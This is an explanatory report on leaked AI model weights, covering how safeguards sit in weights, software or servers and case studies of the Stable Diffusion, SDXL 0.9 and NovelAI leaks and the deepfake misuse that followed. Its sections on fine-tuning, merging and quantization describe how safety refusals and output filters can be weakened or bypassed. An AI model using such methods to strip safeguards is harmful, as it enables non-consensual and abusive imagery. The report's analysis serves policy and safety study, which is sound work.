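# Leaked AI model weights: what happened to the safeguards, and what misuse followed

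## What a weight leak is, and where a model's safeguards sit

A weight leak occurs when an AI model's weights spread to people the developer had not authorized to have them. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file can run and change the model. Several models have leaked since 2022. The image model of NovelAI, which sells AI image generation, leaked that year. Meta's language model LLaMA spread beyond its approved users in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral circulated under the name "miqu" in 2024.

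Two other events are easy to confuse with a leak. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights on purpose. When an intruder logs in to a hosted model with someone else's password, they can use the model but never get the weights, so the provider can cut them off by closing the account.

Model weights can leak through theft, but a person with permission to hold them can also pass them on. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That statement makes sense only for the report's subject, the most capable general-purpose systems, because thieves had taken NovelAI's image model three years earlier.

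### The file and its holder

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in layer after layer, and converts the result into a prediction of what comes next. The smallest LLaMA model has 6.7 billion weights and the largest has 65.2 billion (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). Running one requires the weights and a fairly short program that does the multiplications in the right order. The LLaMA paper gives the number of layers and their dimensions, so the program was easier to get than the weights.

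The file works without a connection to the developer's servers, a copy works as well as the original, and altering the model just means changing some of the numbers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five things that set models with widely available weights apart: more people have access, users can customize the model more deeply, they can run it on their own machines, the developer cannot take it back, and the developer cannot see what anyone does with it. The paper is mainly about deliberate releases, but all five follow from having the file, whether or not the holder has a right to it. The paper gives the first LLaMA as its example of how hard it is to restrict weights to chosen users.

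The developer of a hosted model has many ways to control its use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists usage monitoring, rate limits, revoking access, updating the safeguards, investigating abuse and shutting the model down. The developer loses all of these controls over a copy that someone else has downloaded. Websites that host model files can still take them down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though a determined person can find a copy elsewhere.

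A leak can be worse than a release in that a developer that never meant to publish its weights may not have tested how far an attacker could get by training the model for harmful use. OpenAI ran such a test on private copies of the larger gpt-oss model before publishing the gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these copies stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold in both biology and cyberattacks.

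### Base models and safety training

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and longest stage trains it only to predict text and produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, such as the opening of a news story. If that text is a dangerous question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, since both occur in its training text. LLaMA was a base model, so it had not been trained to refuse.

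Later training turns the base model into an assistant. People rate its answers or write better ones, and the developer trains the model toward the answers they prefer. Safety training is the part that makes the model decline harmful requests or soften its replies to them. It changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, but it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so anyone who has the weights and undoes this training can recover abilities that the refusals had blocked.

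A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the training text before training begins. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, focusing mainly on dangerous biology. Filtering leaves gaps in the model's knowledge instead of teaching it to refuse, and those gaps are harder to reverse than refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

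### Three kinds of safeguard

Bengio and colleagues divide technical safeguards into those "baked into the model parameters" and those that operate while the model is in use. The second group needs to be divided again by where they run, because a leak affects a filter on the user's own computer differently from the same filter on the provider's server.

| Where the safeguard sits | Examples | Does it come with a leaked file? | What the holder can do |
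|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Refusals from safety training; gaps left by filtered training data | Yes | Weaken or remove refusals by altering the weights; gaps are harder to fill |
| In the accompanying software | A filter that checks each finished image | Only if the leak includes the software | Switch it off, or run the weights with other software |
| On the provider's servers | Account checks, rate limits, filters on requests and answers, usage monitoring | No | Nothing to remove |

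The image filter in Stable Diffusion, a picture-generating model, belongs in the middle row. Safeguards of this type work on people who keep the default settings, which may be most people, but they don't stop anyone who wants to remove them.

The bottom row matters most for commercial services. If a company relies heavily on its servers to catch bad requests, the bare weights will be less guarded than the hosted product. OpenAI warns in its model card that businesses building on gpt-oss will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections of OpenAI's hosted models. A test of a hosted service measures all the layers at once, so a high refusal rate there is weak evidence about how the same model would behave if run from a leaked file.

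### Quantization and the size of the file

Whether a leaked model is of any use to someone depends first on whether it fits on their computer. A byte is eight bits, so the size follows from one line of arithmetic:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

People usually call weights "parameters" when counting them. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 65 billion parameters takes 130 gigabytes (GB) and one with 7 billion takes 14 GB.

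Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can encode sixteen values, enough for the whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.70, quantization multiplies every weight in the block by 10, so that the largest becomes 7, and rounds the results to whole numbers. A weight of 0.31 becomes 3.1, which rounds to 3. When the model runs, the program divides 3 by 10 and gets 0.30, slightly less than the original weight. At 4 bits, the 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 33 GB and the 7-billion-parameter model 3.5 GB.

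Real files are a little bigger because they also store the multiplier for each block. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) calculates that one 32-bit multiplier for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight. The program llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, has a compression tool called *quantize*. The tool's documentation lists 4-bit sizes of 38.5 GB for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and 3.9 GB for the smallest, and says that a model needs as much memory as disk space.

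At 16 bits, the largest LLaMA needs at least two of the 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) that data centres use. At 4 bits, it fits on a single 48 GB professional card, or in the main memory of a well-equipped desktop, where it runs more slowly. The smallest model fits on a laptop. A model with a trillion parameters would still take 500 GB at 4 bits, which is too much for nearly every home computer, but a company or a person who rents a server could run it.

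Compression reduces quality only slightly. Older measurements in the llama.cpp documentation give the 7-billion-parameter model a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better) of 5.91 at 16 bits and 6.16 at 4 bits. The 13-billion model scores 5.39 at 4 bits, so it predicts text better than the uncompressed 7-billion model, and it fits in 8 GB, which the smaller model does not. Developers now compress models themselves. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss-120b with most of its 116.8 billion parameters at 4.25 bits so that it runs on one 80 GB processor.

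Rounding billions of weights could also disturb a model's refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. One copy continued harmful replies more often than its original when the tester supplied the first words, another gave in to fewer manipulative prompts than its original, and the third showed no significant change. Compression by itself doesn't reliably remove or preserve safety training, so someone has to test each compressed version against the original.

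### Fine-tuning and merging

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It can teach a model to follow instructions, write in a certain style or know a specialist field. With different examples, it can also teach the model to stop refusing requests. A fine-tuned model is a derivative, as is any other model made from an existing model's weights, including merged and compressed ones.

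Training takes far more memory than running, because the computer must keep track of how to adjust every weight. For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, ordinary fine-tuning needed more than 780 GB of GPU memory. In May 2023 Dettmers and colleagues cut this to under 48 GB, one card's worth. Their method compresses the original weights to 4 bits, freezes them, and trains only a small add-on known as an adapter. Where a layer of the original model computes XW, with X the input and W the frozen weights, the altered layer computes

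XW + s·XL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are two thin grids of new numbers and s is a fixed scaling factor. Only L₁ and L₂ change in training. For a 7-billion-parameter model a typical adapter takes up 26 megabytes, small enough to email, and anyone who already has the original weights can apply it.

They trained their best model in 24 hours on one GPU. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 2,048 GPUs for about 21 days, or roughly a million GPU-hours. Someone with leaked weights already has the result of that longer training and needs only the 24 GPU-hours to modify the model.

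Merging takes even less compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines it as combining the parameters of several networks into one model without additional training. The simplest version averages two models weight by weight. This works for models fine-tuned from the same base, because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, but it fails for models trained separately from scratch, because the weight in a given position does a different job in each. Under standard assumptions, the error of the averaged model exceeds the mean error of its two parents by at most a constant times the squared distance between their weights. A hobbyist can therefore merge a derivative that writes well with another that codes well.

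Merging can also weaken safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blending instruction-trained models with their own base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic writing fell toward the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper calls the base model the "Safety Floor" and argues that such merges add no new risk because the base model is already public. That argument is reasonable for an open-weight family, but it does not apply when a leak makes an unpublished base model available for the first time.

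### Five questions and a test of cause

Leaks differ a good deal in what escaped and from whom. Five questions make them comparable.

1. How did the weights get out? An intruder may have taken them, or a customer or researcher with legitimate access may have passed them on.
2. How soon did derivatives appear? The clock runs from the first public copy to the first altered one.
3. What safeguards existed, and of which kind?
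4. Did they survive? For a base model without safety training there were no trained refusals to lose, which is a different finding from refusals that someone removed.
5. What misuse is on record? A record here means a court case, an investigation or a similar account that ties a harmful act to the leaked model or to one of its derivatives. A prediction of misuse does not count, and neither does a demonstration that misuse is possible.

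Even if the answer to the fifth question is yes, the leak may not have made any difference. The test of cause is whether the misuse would have happened without the leak. If a spammer used a leaked model when an equally good one was free to download, the spam would very likely have gone out anyway. The answer can also depend on dates. If the developer published the same weights two weeks after the leak, the leak can account only for what people did in those two weeks, or for what they did later that they could not have done without the extra two weeks.

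The test adapts the idea of marginal risk from the debate on open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for the misuse a model adds beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already allow. They examined seven kinds of misuse and found that, for most of them, past studies had not clearly measured marginal risk. California's *SB 53* (2025) sets a related condition, treating unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident" only if death or bodily injury results.

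The test has two problems. The first is that small additions to risk can accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a series of releases may raise the total considerably even if each looked acceptable next to the one before. The same could hold for leaks. The second is that the evidence is incomplete. Nobody monitors a model on a private computer, and people can seldom tell which model produced a text or image, so the recorded misuse is a minimum. The gap between recorded and actual misuse probably varies with the type of harm. A fake image that reaches its victim may be discovered, while a person who gets advice from a model at home leaves almost no trace.

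## Stable Diffusion, 2022, and SDXL 0.9, 2023: image models leaked before release

Stable Diffusion generates pictures from written descriptions. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, and Stability AI, a London start-up, trained the model on its computers and managed the release. In August 2022, the weights appeared on the anonymous message board 4chan a few days before the company published them. In July 2023, a test version of a successor, SDXL 0.9, leaked a few weeks before the finished model came out. These short gaps limit how much misuse either leak can have caused, though some 4chan users did make fake nudes of celebrities before Stable Diffusion's official release.

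### Who held the weights in August 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to researchers first, on August 10, 2022. According to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, approved applicants could get the weights through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and a public release would follow "soon". ActuIA, a French trade publication, put the number of researchers at about 1,000. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, but they used the model through the chat service Discord and didn't need the weights.

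*Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) records both the researchers' terms and the public terms that replaced them. The old terms allowed research use only and barred holders from distributing the weights "directly or indirectly" without the authors' consent. The file stayed private mainly because holders had agreed to those terms. The model ran on home graphics cards with under 10 GB of memory, so almost anyone with a gaming PC could use a copy. Accounts of the leak don't identify who passed the file on, but it had about a thousand authorized holders, so one of them is a more likely source than a break-in.

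The date of the leak is uncertain by a couple of days. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, is dated August 17, which may be when the model was uploaded or when it was first misused. Another account points to August 19. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers who criticized the release that autumn, wrote only that the leak came a few days before August 22. The model therefore leaked about three to five days before its release.

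The public release came on August 22, as Willison (2022) noted that day in *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. Researchers had version 1.3 (440,000 training steps), and the public got version 1.4 (470,000). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the difference as "a few extra training steps". Whichever version reached 4chan was nearly the same as the model everyone could download the following week.

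### The image filter

The public package included a filter, which Stability AI called a Safety Classifier, and it was on by default. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme* explains how it worked. After the model finished a picture, the filter, a separate neural network, converted the picture into a list of numbers representing its content and compared that list with stored lists for a set of sexual concepts. Each concept had its own hand-set cut-off, and a picture that came too close to any of them failed the check. Esser's version of the program then replaced it with a picture of the singer Rick Astley, a long-running internet joke.

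The developers hid the filter's list of concepts to make it harder to work out what the filter would miss. This secrecy helps against users who can't avoid the filter, but someone running the model at home can use the weights just as well in a program that never calls it.

The weights had no built-in refusals to make up for this. The model had learned from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web that, as its developers acknowledged, contained adult material. It could generate nudes, and the filter only hid them afterwards. Stability AI wrote that users could readily adjust the filter and that it removed outputs "that may not be desired by the model user"; the company did not present it as a barrier. That aim is sensible for a user who asks for a beach scene and does not want nudity, but it does not protect the person depicted when the user wants a nude image.

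The leaked copies may not have included the filter. The file history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022), the Munich group's page for the public version, shows that a developer added the filter's weights on August 20, after both dates given for the leak. For the reason above, this probably made little difference to what people on 4chan could do.

Esser's release also added an invisible watermark, meant to help viewers recognize machine-made images. The program added it after generating the image, so it had the same weakness as the filter. The new licence forbade using the model to harass or defame people and reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but nobody can remotely restrict a file on an offline computer.

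Even when fully enabled, the filter checked for sexual content but not for who was in the picture. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted on August 18 that the model lacked the filters that kept OpenAI's DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures. In a column that ran in the Taipei Times (2022), Parmy Olson described using the model to make "photos" of Boris Johnson dancing with a young woman and Tom Cruise walking through the rubble of Ukraine. Most looked fake to Olson, though a few might have fooled a gullible viewer.

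OpenAI also filtered DALL-E 2's finished images, but it did this on its own servers. It filtered requests too, and banned users who kept trying to get prohibited images. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive images out of it. Their evidence was anecdotal, mostly posts by frustrated users, but it suggests that checking finished images can work when users can't bypass the check.

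### The celebrity deepfakes

The recorded misuse before the August 22 release was by 4chan users, who reportedly used the leaked model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database. ActuIA likewise reported images of naked public figures and pornographic scenes. Neither source gives the number of images or indicates how far they spread. The database entry relies on a single TechCrunch article about the model's "first week", a phrase that leaves unclear which images were made before the release. This evidence is barely enough to tie a harmful act to the leaked weights.

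The better-documented events came after the release. On August 24 Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, and a notice on one of them cited the site's rule against non-consensual intimate media. Baio (2022), in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*, presumed that a sudden influx of fake nudes of famous women had prompted the bans. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), an entry in its incident monitor, treats the episode as harm from an open-source model and does not mention the leak. Forum members may also have had the leaked file, so some of the pictures could have been a week old, and there is now no way to tell which were made before the release.

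Stability AI changed its approach in November with version 2.0, which Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, described as trained without sexual images and less able to produce pictures of celebrities. Fortune (2023) said the change followed reports of users creating celebrity nudes. The new version moved the safeguard from the software into the weights, where it is harder to undo, but this only affected people who chose that version. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, made the same objection to a July 2023 update in its review *Stable Diffusion*, saying that developers could remove the protections or build on an older model.

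Many people did build on the older models. NovelAI's image model, stolen later in 2022, was a derivative of Stable Diffusion. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand*, a summary of a 2025 study, reports almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people, with about 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% targeted women. The developers had released the underlying models on purpose, so a few days of leaked access in August 2022 can explain very little of this harm.

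### SDXL 0.9

Runway, one of the partners behind Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 itself, so the next disputed release was arguably not a leak. A takedown request followed. *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion of the request on Hugging Face, shows that the website marked the model's rights as disputed because it didn't know what Runway and Stability AI had agreed. Organizations that build a model together may disagree about who can authorize its release.

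SDXL 0.9 is a clearer case. Stability AI announced it in June 2023 as a preview of version 1.0, due in mid-July. Customers could use it on the company's own service and a few others. Researchers could apply for the weights with an academic email address, under a non-commercial, research-only licence, for a limited period in which the company would collect feedback and refine the model. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* bound anyone who clicked "I Accept" or used the software, which on paper included people using a leaked copy. It is unclear whether a court would have enforced it against someone who had never seen the page.

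A leaked copy of the model would be easy to run. The model had 3.5 billion parameters, or 6.6 billion with a second model that added fine detail, and it ran on a home graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The company also planned to publish the code for running it, so anyone with the weights would have the software they needed.

In early July 2023, someone leaked the SDXL 0.9 weights. A day later, Aituts' newsletter *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month* described the copy as "spreading like wildfire" and said the official release was planned for July 18. Joe Penna, a core member of Stability AI's team, joined a Reddit thread about the leak and opened by asking whether he was proud of the people there. His tone was very different from the language of the licence, which makes sense given that Stability AI was about to give the model away.

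Version 1.0 came out on July 26, eight days after the date in the newsletter, so the leak evidently did not bring the release forward. It may have delayed the release, but the company had marked the mid-July target as still to be confirmed, and software often ships a week late anyway.

The leak let people bypass the application process, but there appears to be no public record of a harmful act tied to the leaked copy. This is unsurprising, because by July 2023 anyone who wanted to make fake nudes had had free models for almost a year and could also use thousands of derivatives. The leak gave them sharper pictures (1024 pixels square, compared with 512 for the first Stable Diffusion) about three weeks before the public release.

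### What a head start of days can add

From August 22, 2022, anyone could legally download Stable Diffusion and run it without the filter. Under the test of cause, the later deepfakes therefore count as results of the release. The leak can account for pictures made in the three to five days before the release, and perhaps for a few later ones by people who had used that time to practise. Many of the early pictures would probably have been made within the week anyway, since the same people could then have run practically the same model without its filter.

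The evidence leans against the leak having hastened the release. Casper and colleagues describe August 22 as the planned date, and Stability AI wrote of weeks of preparation with Hugging Face's legal and ethics teams. But on August 18 ETCentric reported that the company expected to publish in the coming weeks, and it published four days later. Seeing its model on 4chan may have given the company less reason to wait. If so, the leak matters more, because it brought everything forward by weeks.

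Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, made a similar but broader argument for the release. He told Olson that a rise in fake images was inevitable and that people would adjust. Olson was uneasy about the release but agreed that someone else would have put out such a tool if Stability AI had not. That was a guess about rivals, and two of the most important were holding back at the time. Google would not release its Imagen model, and OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its servers. Judging what would have happened without the leak takes much less guesswork, because Stability AI itself published nearly the same file on a known date.

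Counting this way leaves out the people in the pictures. Casper and colleagues describe a journalist whose face appeared in a fake sex video before Stable Diffusion existed. She received death threats, could not eat and stopped writing for months. If a woman's fake nude circulated on 4chan on August 19, it would not help her that a stranger could have made one on August 23. The stranger might not have bothered, or might have picked someone else. Even if the average harm hardly changes, she suffers the full harm, and copies of the picture can circulate for years. Even a small head start therefore seems to matter, but this does not show that the total harm was large, and nobody has traced an individual victim to those days.

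Casper and colleagues also argue that delay is valuable because it gives regulation and safety work time to catch up. Five days gives them almost no extra time, so the argument is mainly a criticism of the release. They openly blame Stability AI for the release and OpenAI for setting the example.

The leaks also took away Stability AI's chance to withhold the models. A research stage lets a developer find problems while it can still fix the model or cancel the launch. Once the file was on 4chan, the model would have spread even if Stability AI had cancelled the release. The company went ahead with the releases in both 2022 and 2023, so losing that option had no visible effect. The loss would matter far more with a model that testing showed was too dangerous to publish. Leaks at this stage have continued, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B leaked shortly before its release in 2024.

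## NovelAI, 2022: a commercial image model stolen from its developer

The US company Anlatan develops NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories with AI. On October 3, 2022, the service added an image generator that specialized in anime. On October 6, Anlatan announced a security breach, and people were soon sharing its code and models through file sharing. When Stable Diffusion leaked, Stability AI published it within a week. Anlatan had announced no plan to publish its models and did not do so for almost two years, so this leak had far longer to have an effect before an official release.

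### The break-in and the takedown notices

Only paying subscribers could use the image generator, and the cheapest plan cost $10 a month. In the comments under the launch post by ainiwaffles, NovelAI's community manager, one user asked for a version to run at home. Another replied that this would not fit the business, because people could pass the model on. A third thought it "slimy" to train on art and labels that volunteers had posted for free and then restrict access to the result.

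Anlatan announced on Twitter on October 6 that an intruder had broken into its code repository on GitHub and that NovelAI's source code had leaked. The Japanese technology site ASCII.jp later wrote that the leak reportedly happened on October 8, which may be when the files began to spread widely. It added that the code was very likely genuine, though how the intruder got in was not public.

The announcement mentioned only source code, but Anlatan's later complaints show that more was stolen. In a takedown notice of November 30, published by GitHub (2022), Anlatan accused a user of distributing its "model and development code" and part of the system that ran its service. Two complaints to Google, dated November 12, concern files of leaked weights. Anyone who downloaded the whole collection therefore had both the model and NovelAI's own program for running it.

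On the GitHub form, Anlatan answered no to the question of whether any technical measures controlled access to the copyrighted material. This suggests that nothing in the files themselves stopped a stranger from using them. It doesn't mean that the company had no passwords, because the question is about copy protection and the original code was in a private repository.

Anlatan wrote in the notice that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code, and it listed 23 copies of the repository that other people had made. Hugging Face also lists a takedown notice from NovelAI, dated November 22. These notices came between five and eight weeks after the announcement. They could make the files harder to find on large websites, but no single company can delete every copy because file sharing passes data directly between users' computers.

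### What NovelAI had added to Stable Diffusion

NovelAI started from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone could download, so the leak was valuable for the changes NovelAI had made. The company described many of them in a technical post that was public by October 11, five days after it announced the break-in. NovelAI also said in the post that it had access to Stable Diffusion for research before the public launch.

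The training pictures came largely from Danbooru, an anime image board whose users label each picture with detailed tags. Training on these labels lets a model follow prompts made of tags. One of NovelAI's example prompts describes a girl waving at the viewer, with purple eyes, short blonde hair, a ruffled red blouse, a pleated skirt and a green scarf. Danbooru publicly disowned the project, and many artists objected that the site had reposted their work without permission.

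NovelAI changed how Stable Diffusion processes prompts, partly to get each colour onto the right object. Stable Diffusion passes a prompt through a separate network called CLIP, which has a series of layers, and uses the output of the last one. When NovelAI tried this with the prompt "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress", the red tended to spread to the character's hair and eyes. Training on the output of the second-to-last layer helped the model keep such details apart. The company also raised the maximum prompt length from 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 225 by feeding CLIP up to three chunks of 75.

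Another change dealt with missing heads and feet. Developers usually train image models on square pictures, so they cut the sides off anything wide and the top and bottom off anything tall. The model then sees a picture labelled "crown" in which the crown is gone. NovelAI sorted its pictures by shape instead and trained on one shape at a time. For each width *w*, in steps of 64 pixels from 256 to 1,024, its program looked for the largest height *h* that satisfied

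w × h ≤ 512 × 768 and h ≤ 1,024

For example, a width of 512 gives a height of 768, and a width of 384 gives 1,024. The program repeated this with width and height swapped, then put each picture in the group whose proportions were closest to its own. It still had to trim most pictures slightly, usually by less than 32 pixels.

The company also built add-on modules that steered the model towards a particular style or subject, which it called hypernetworks. Stable Diffusion combines the unfinished picture with the prompt in a calculation called cross-attention:

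softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q comes from the picture, and K and V come from the prompt. The length of each row in Q and K is d, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. A hypernetwork is a small extra network that alters K and V and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. NovelAI found that this worked as well as fine-tuning or better, especially with few example pictures.

Subscribers noticed the difference at once. One commenter under ainiwaffles' post called the model "insanely better" than Stable Diffusion 1.4, and another found it more coherent than the anime models they had been running at home. These are enthusiasts' impressions, but they also confirm that free anime models already existed. The documentation for PaddleNLP, a library of AI software, describes one that was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 680,000 pictures, with a license that lets anyone share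 it, even commercially. People who took NovelAI's weights could already make anime pictures for free, but the stolen model made better ones.

### A model with almost no safeguards to remove

NovelAI offered its anime model in two versions. *Image Generation Models*, NovelAI's user guide, says the curated version was trained on a smaller set of "cleaner and more focused images", while the full version was trained on a larger set and may handle "cruder concepts" more easily. The guide recommends the curated version to people who want to avoid accidentally generating sensitive images, for instance while streaming video.

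The curated version did have a limit in its weights, the kind that comes from filtering training data. One subscriber complained that the service couldn't produce explicit pictures, and another guessed that the company had banned them. The first subscriber later reported that switching from the curated version to the full one had solved the problem. Every subscriber could make the same switch, so the limit helped people avoid explicit pictures they hadn't asked for but didn't stop anyone who wanted them.

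The full version seems to have had no trained limit on what it would draw. NovelAI's technical post describes the model's design at length without mentioning a safety mechanism. Danbooru has detailed tags for sexual content, and a commenter remarked that many of them worked "shockingly well". Fine-tuning had thus made the model better at sexual drawings than the original Stable Diffusion. The leak did not remove that ability, and nobody needed to retrain the model to get such pictures.

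The service's rules added few safeguards. The launch message, which Dataconomy (2022) reproduced, promised a tool for visualizing ideas "without limitations". Users understood the terms of service to forbid harmful content and allow legal adult content, and several wrote that the company neither filtered pictures nor watched what people made. These accounts come from customers, one of whom had to deny being an employee, but they are consistent with Anlatan's statement that it did not store the pictures on its servers.

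People who ran the leaked model themselves therefore no longer faced a paid account, a set of terms or the company's power to close the account. These controls had some value, because a bank transaction can discourage someone from committing a crime and gives investigators a place to start. But NovelAI had far fewer controls than OpenAI had for DALL-E 2.

The main practical limit on the model's misuse was its drawing style. One commenter believed that NovelAI had left out photorealistic people to avoid legal trouble while keeping the service uncensored. Another got results resembling a hyperrealistic oil painting by adding certain tags, and the community manager also suggested tags for realism. Nobody in the discussion claimed to have made an image that would pass for a photograph. The model would therefore have been a poor tool for making fake nudes of real people, at least until someone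 combined it with a model trained on photographs.

### The dispute over the interface

Many people ran Stable Diffusion at home through a free, open-source interface maintained by a single pseudonymous programmer. Within days of the leak, the programmer added support for loading hypernetworks, a type of module included in NovelAI's stolen files. Critics accused the programmer of copying NovelAI's code, and Stability AI banned the programmer from its Discord server. The programmer denied copying the code. Supporters who had searched the leaked files replied that NovelAI had copied lines from the interface.

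Similar code is weak evidence of copying here, because both programs modified the same public Stable Diffusion code and there are only so many ways to alter K and V at the same point in it. The timing is stronger evidence. In early October 2022, the leak was the only source of NovelAI's modules outside the company, so the new feature mainly served people who had the stolen files. But a programmer can make software read a file format without copying anyone's code, and people often treated these two accusations as one.

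The feature probably had a modest effect on how far the weights spread. NovelAI's model was a version of Stable Diffusion, so existing programs needed only small changes to run it well, and the leak also included NovelAI's own program. But the interface was already on many people's computers and was easier to use than the stolen server code.

### Merges and disputed ancestry

Hobbyists began merging the leaked model with others that autumn. No reliable record gives the date of the first merge, but by the end of 2022 some makers of anime merges were publishing recipes that listed NovelAI's model and its proportion. Merging worked well because NovelAI's model and most of its free rivals came from the same Stable Diffusion weights. In a few minutes, a merge could add photographic realism to NovelAI's ability to follow tags.

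A published recipe that lists the leaked weights is good evidence that a model was derived from them, because its author had no obvious reason to say so if it wasn't true. Many derivatives had no published recipe, so people had to judge them by how their pictures looked. About half a year after the leak, an anonymous forum complaint accused a widely used anime model of infringing Anlatan's copyright. The accuser cited comparison pictures of one cartoon character, a supposed confession by the model's publisher, and the two complaints Anlatan had sent to Google. Other users called the complaint spam and pointed out that Anlatan had sent no notice to that model's publisher.

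The sceptics had a point about the documents. Anlatan's complaints concern programs that distributed the leaked weights themselves, and don't mention the later model. The comparison pictures aren't decisive either, because two models trained on the same Danbooru pictures may draw the same character in much the same way. The accusation remains plausible but unproven, and the same is probably true for many other anime models from that winter.

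The weights themselves could provide a better test. Suppose someone makes a model M by mixing NovelAI's model N, in proportion *a*, with another model P, and that N and P both come from the Stable Diffusion weights B. Then

M − B = a(N − B) + (1 − a)(P − B)

The difference between the suspect model's weights and Stable Diffusion's contains a scaled-down copy of NovelAI's changes. A model trained separately on similar pictures would be unlikely to match those changes weight by weight. Further fine-tuning and repeated merging blur the pattern. If each merge is an equal blend with an unrelated model, NovelAI's share falls from a half to a quarter to an eighth, so a model described as a "derivative" may have only a fairly weak connection to NovelAI's.

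Anime models built on SDXL 1.0 do not inherit the stolen weights. *Illustrious* (2024), a paper on one family of these models, lists several from that period, including its own, trained on between 7.5 million and 20 million pictures. SDXL has a different structure from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so developers cannot average the two models' weights. A developer could still train an SDXL model on pictures from an older merge, but that would pass on a style and none of the stolen weights.

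NovelAI also moved to SDXL. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a model the company trained on about 6 million pictures, mostly illustrations with detailed tags. The company has trained its image models from scratch since version 4, and it reports using 268,000 GPU-hours on version 5. It may well have lost subscribers to free derivatives of its first model, but it stayed in business.

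### The official release

NovelAI itself eventually published the stolen model. The release's file history begins on August 20, evidently in 2024, more than 22 months after the break-in. The company described the model as its oldest, trained on its full dataset, and offered it for research and personal use. It carries both the licence that came with Stable Diffusion, which forbids certain harmful uses, and a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. NovelAI has since retired three other models and released them on the same terms: the curated version, an early model for drawing animal characters, and the second version of its anime model.

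NovelAI's package included only the network that generates the picture and the one that converts it into pixels. The company told users to copy anything else they needed from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It therefore released its full model without adding an image filter, which supports the impression that it had never relied on one.

By 2024 the model was two generations out of date, and people could already get most of what the company released. The release did give researchers a lawful copy for testing suspected derivatives. Until then, the leak had been the only source of these weights. That period covered nearly all of the time in which the model was worth having, so the company's later release explains almost nothing about the early merges. For Stable Diffusion, the equivalent period lasted less than a week.

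### Abusive imagery from downloadable models

The most serious misuse of downloadable image models is making child sexual abuse material. For *How AI Is Being Used to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, counted 20,254 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough for British law to treat them like photographs, and another 416 broke a separate law that covers drawings and other non-photographic images. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

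Earlier that year, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff had found in *Generative ML and CSAM* (2023) that realistic AI images made up less than 1% of the files in a sample of communities devoted to child abuse. They expected the share to grow as the tools improved. The two findings are compatible because a small share of a very large trade is still thousands of images, and the charity had picked a forum where AI images were common.

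Research on model-sharing websites has focused on adults. For example, the study that Fraunhofer AISEC summarized examined variants that depict particular people, and an anime model was not especially good at imitating real faces.

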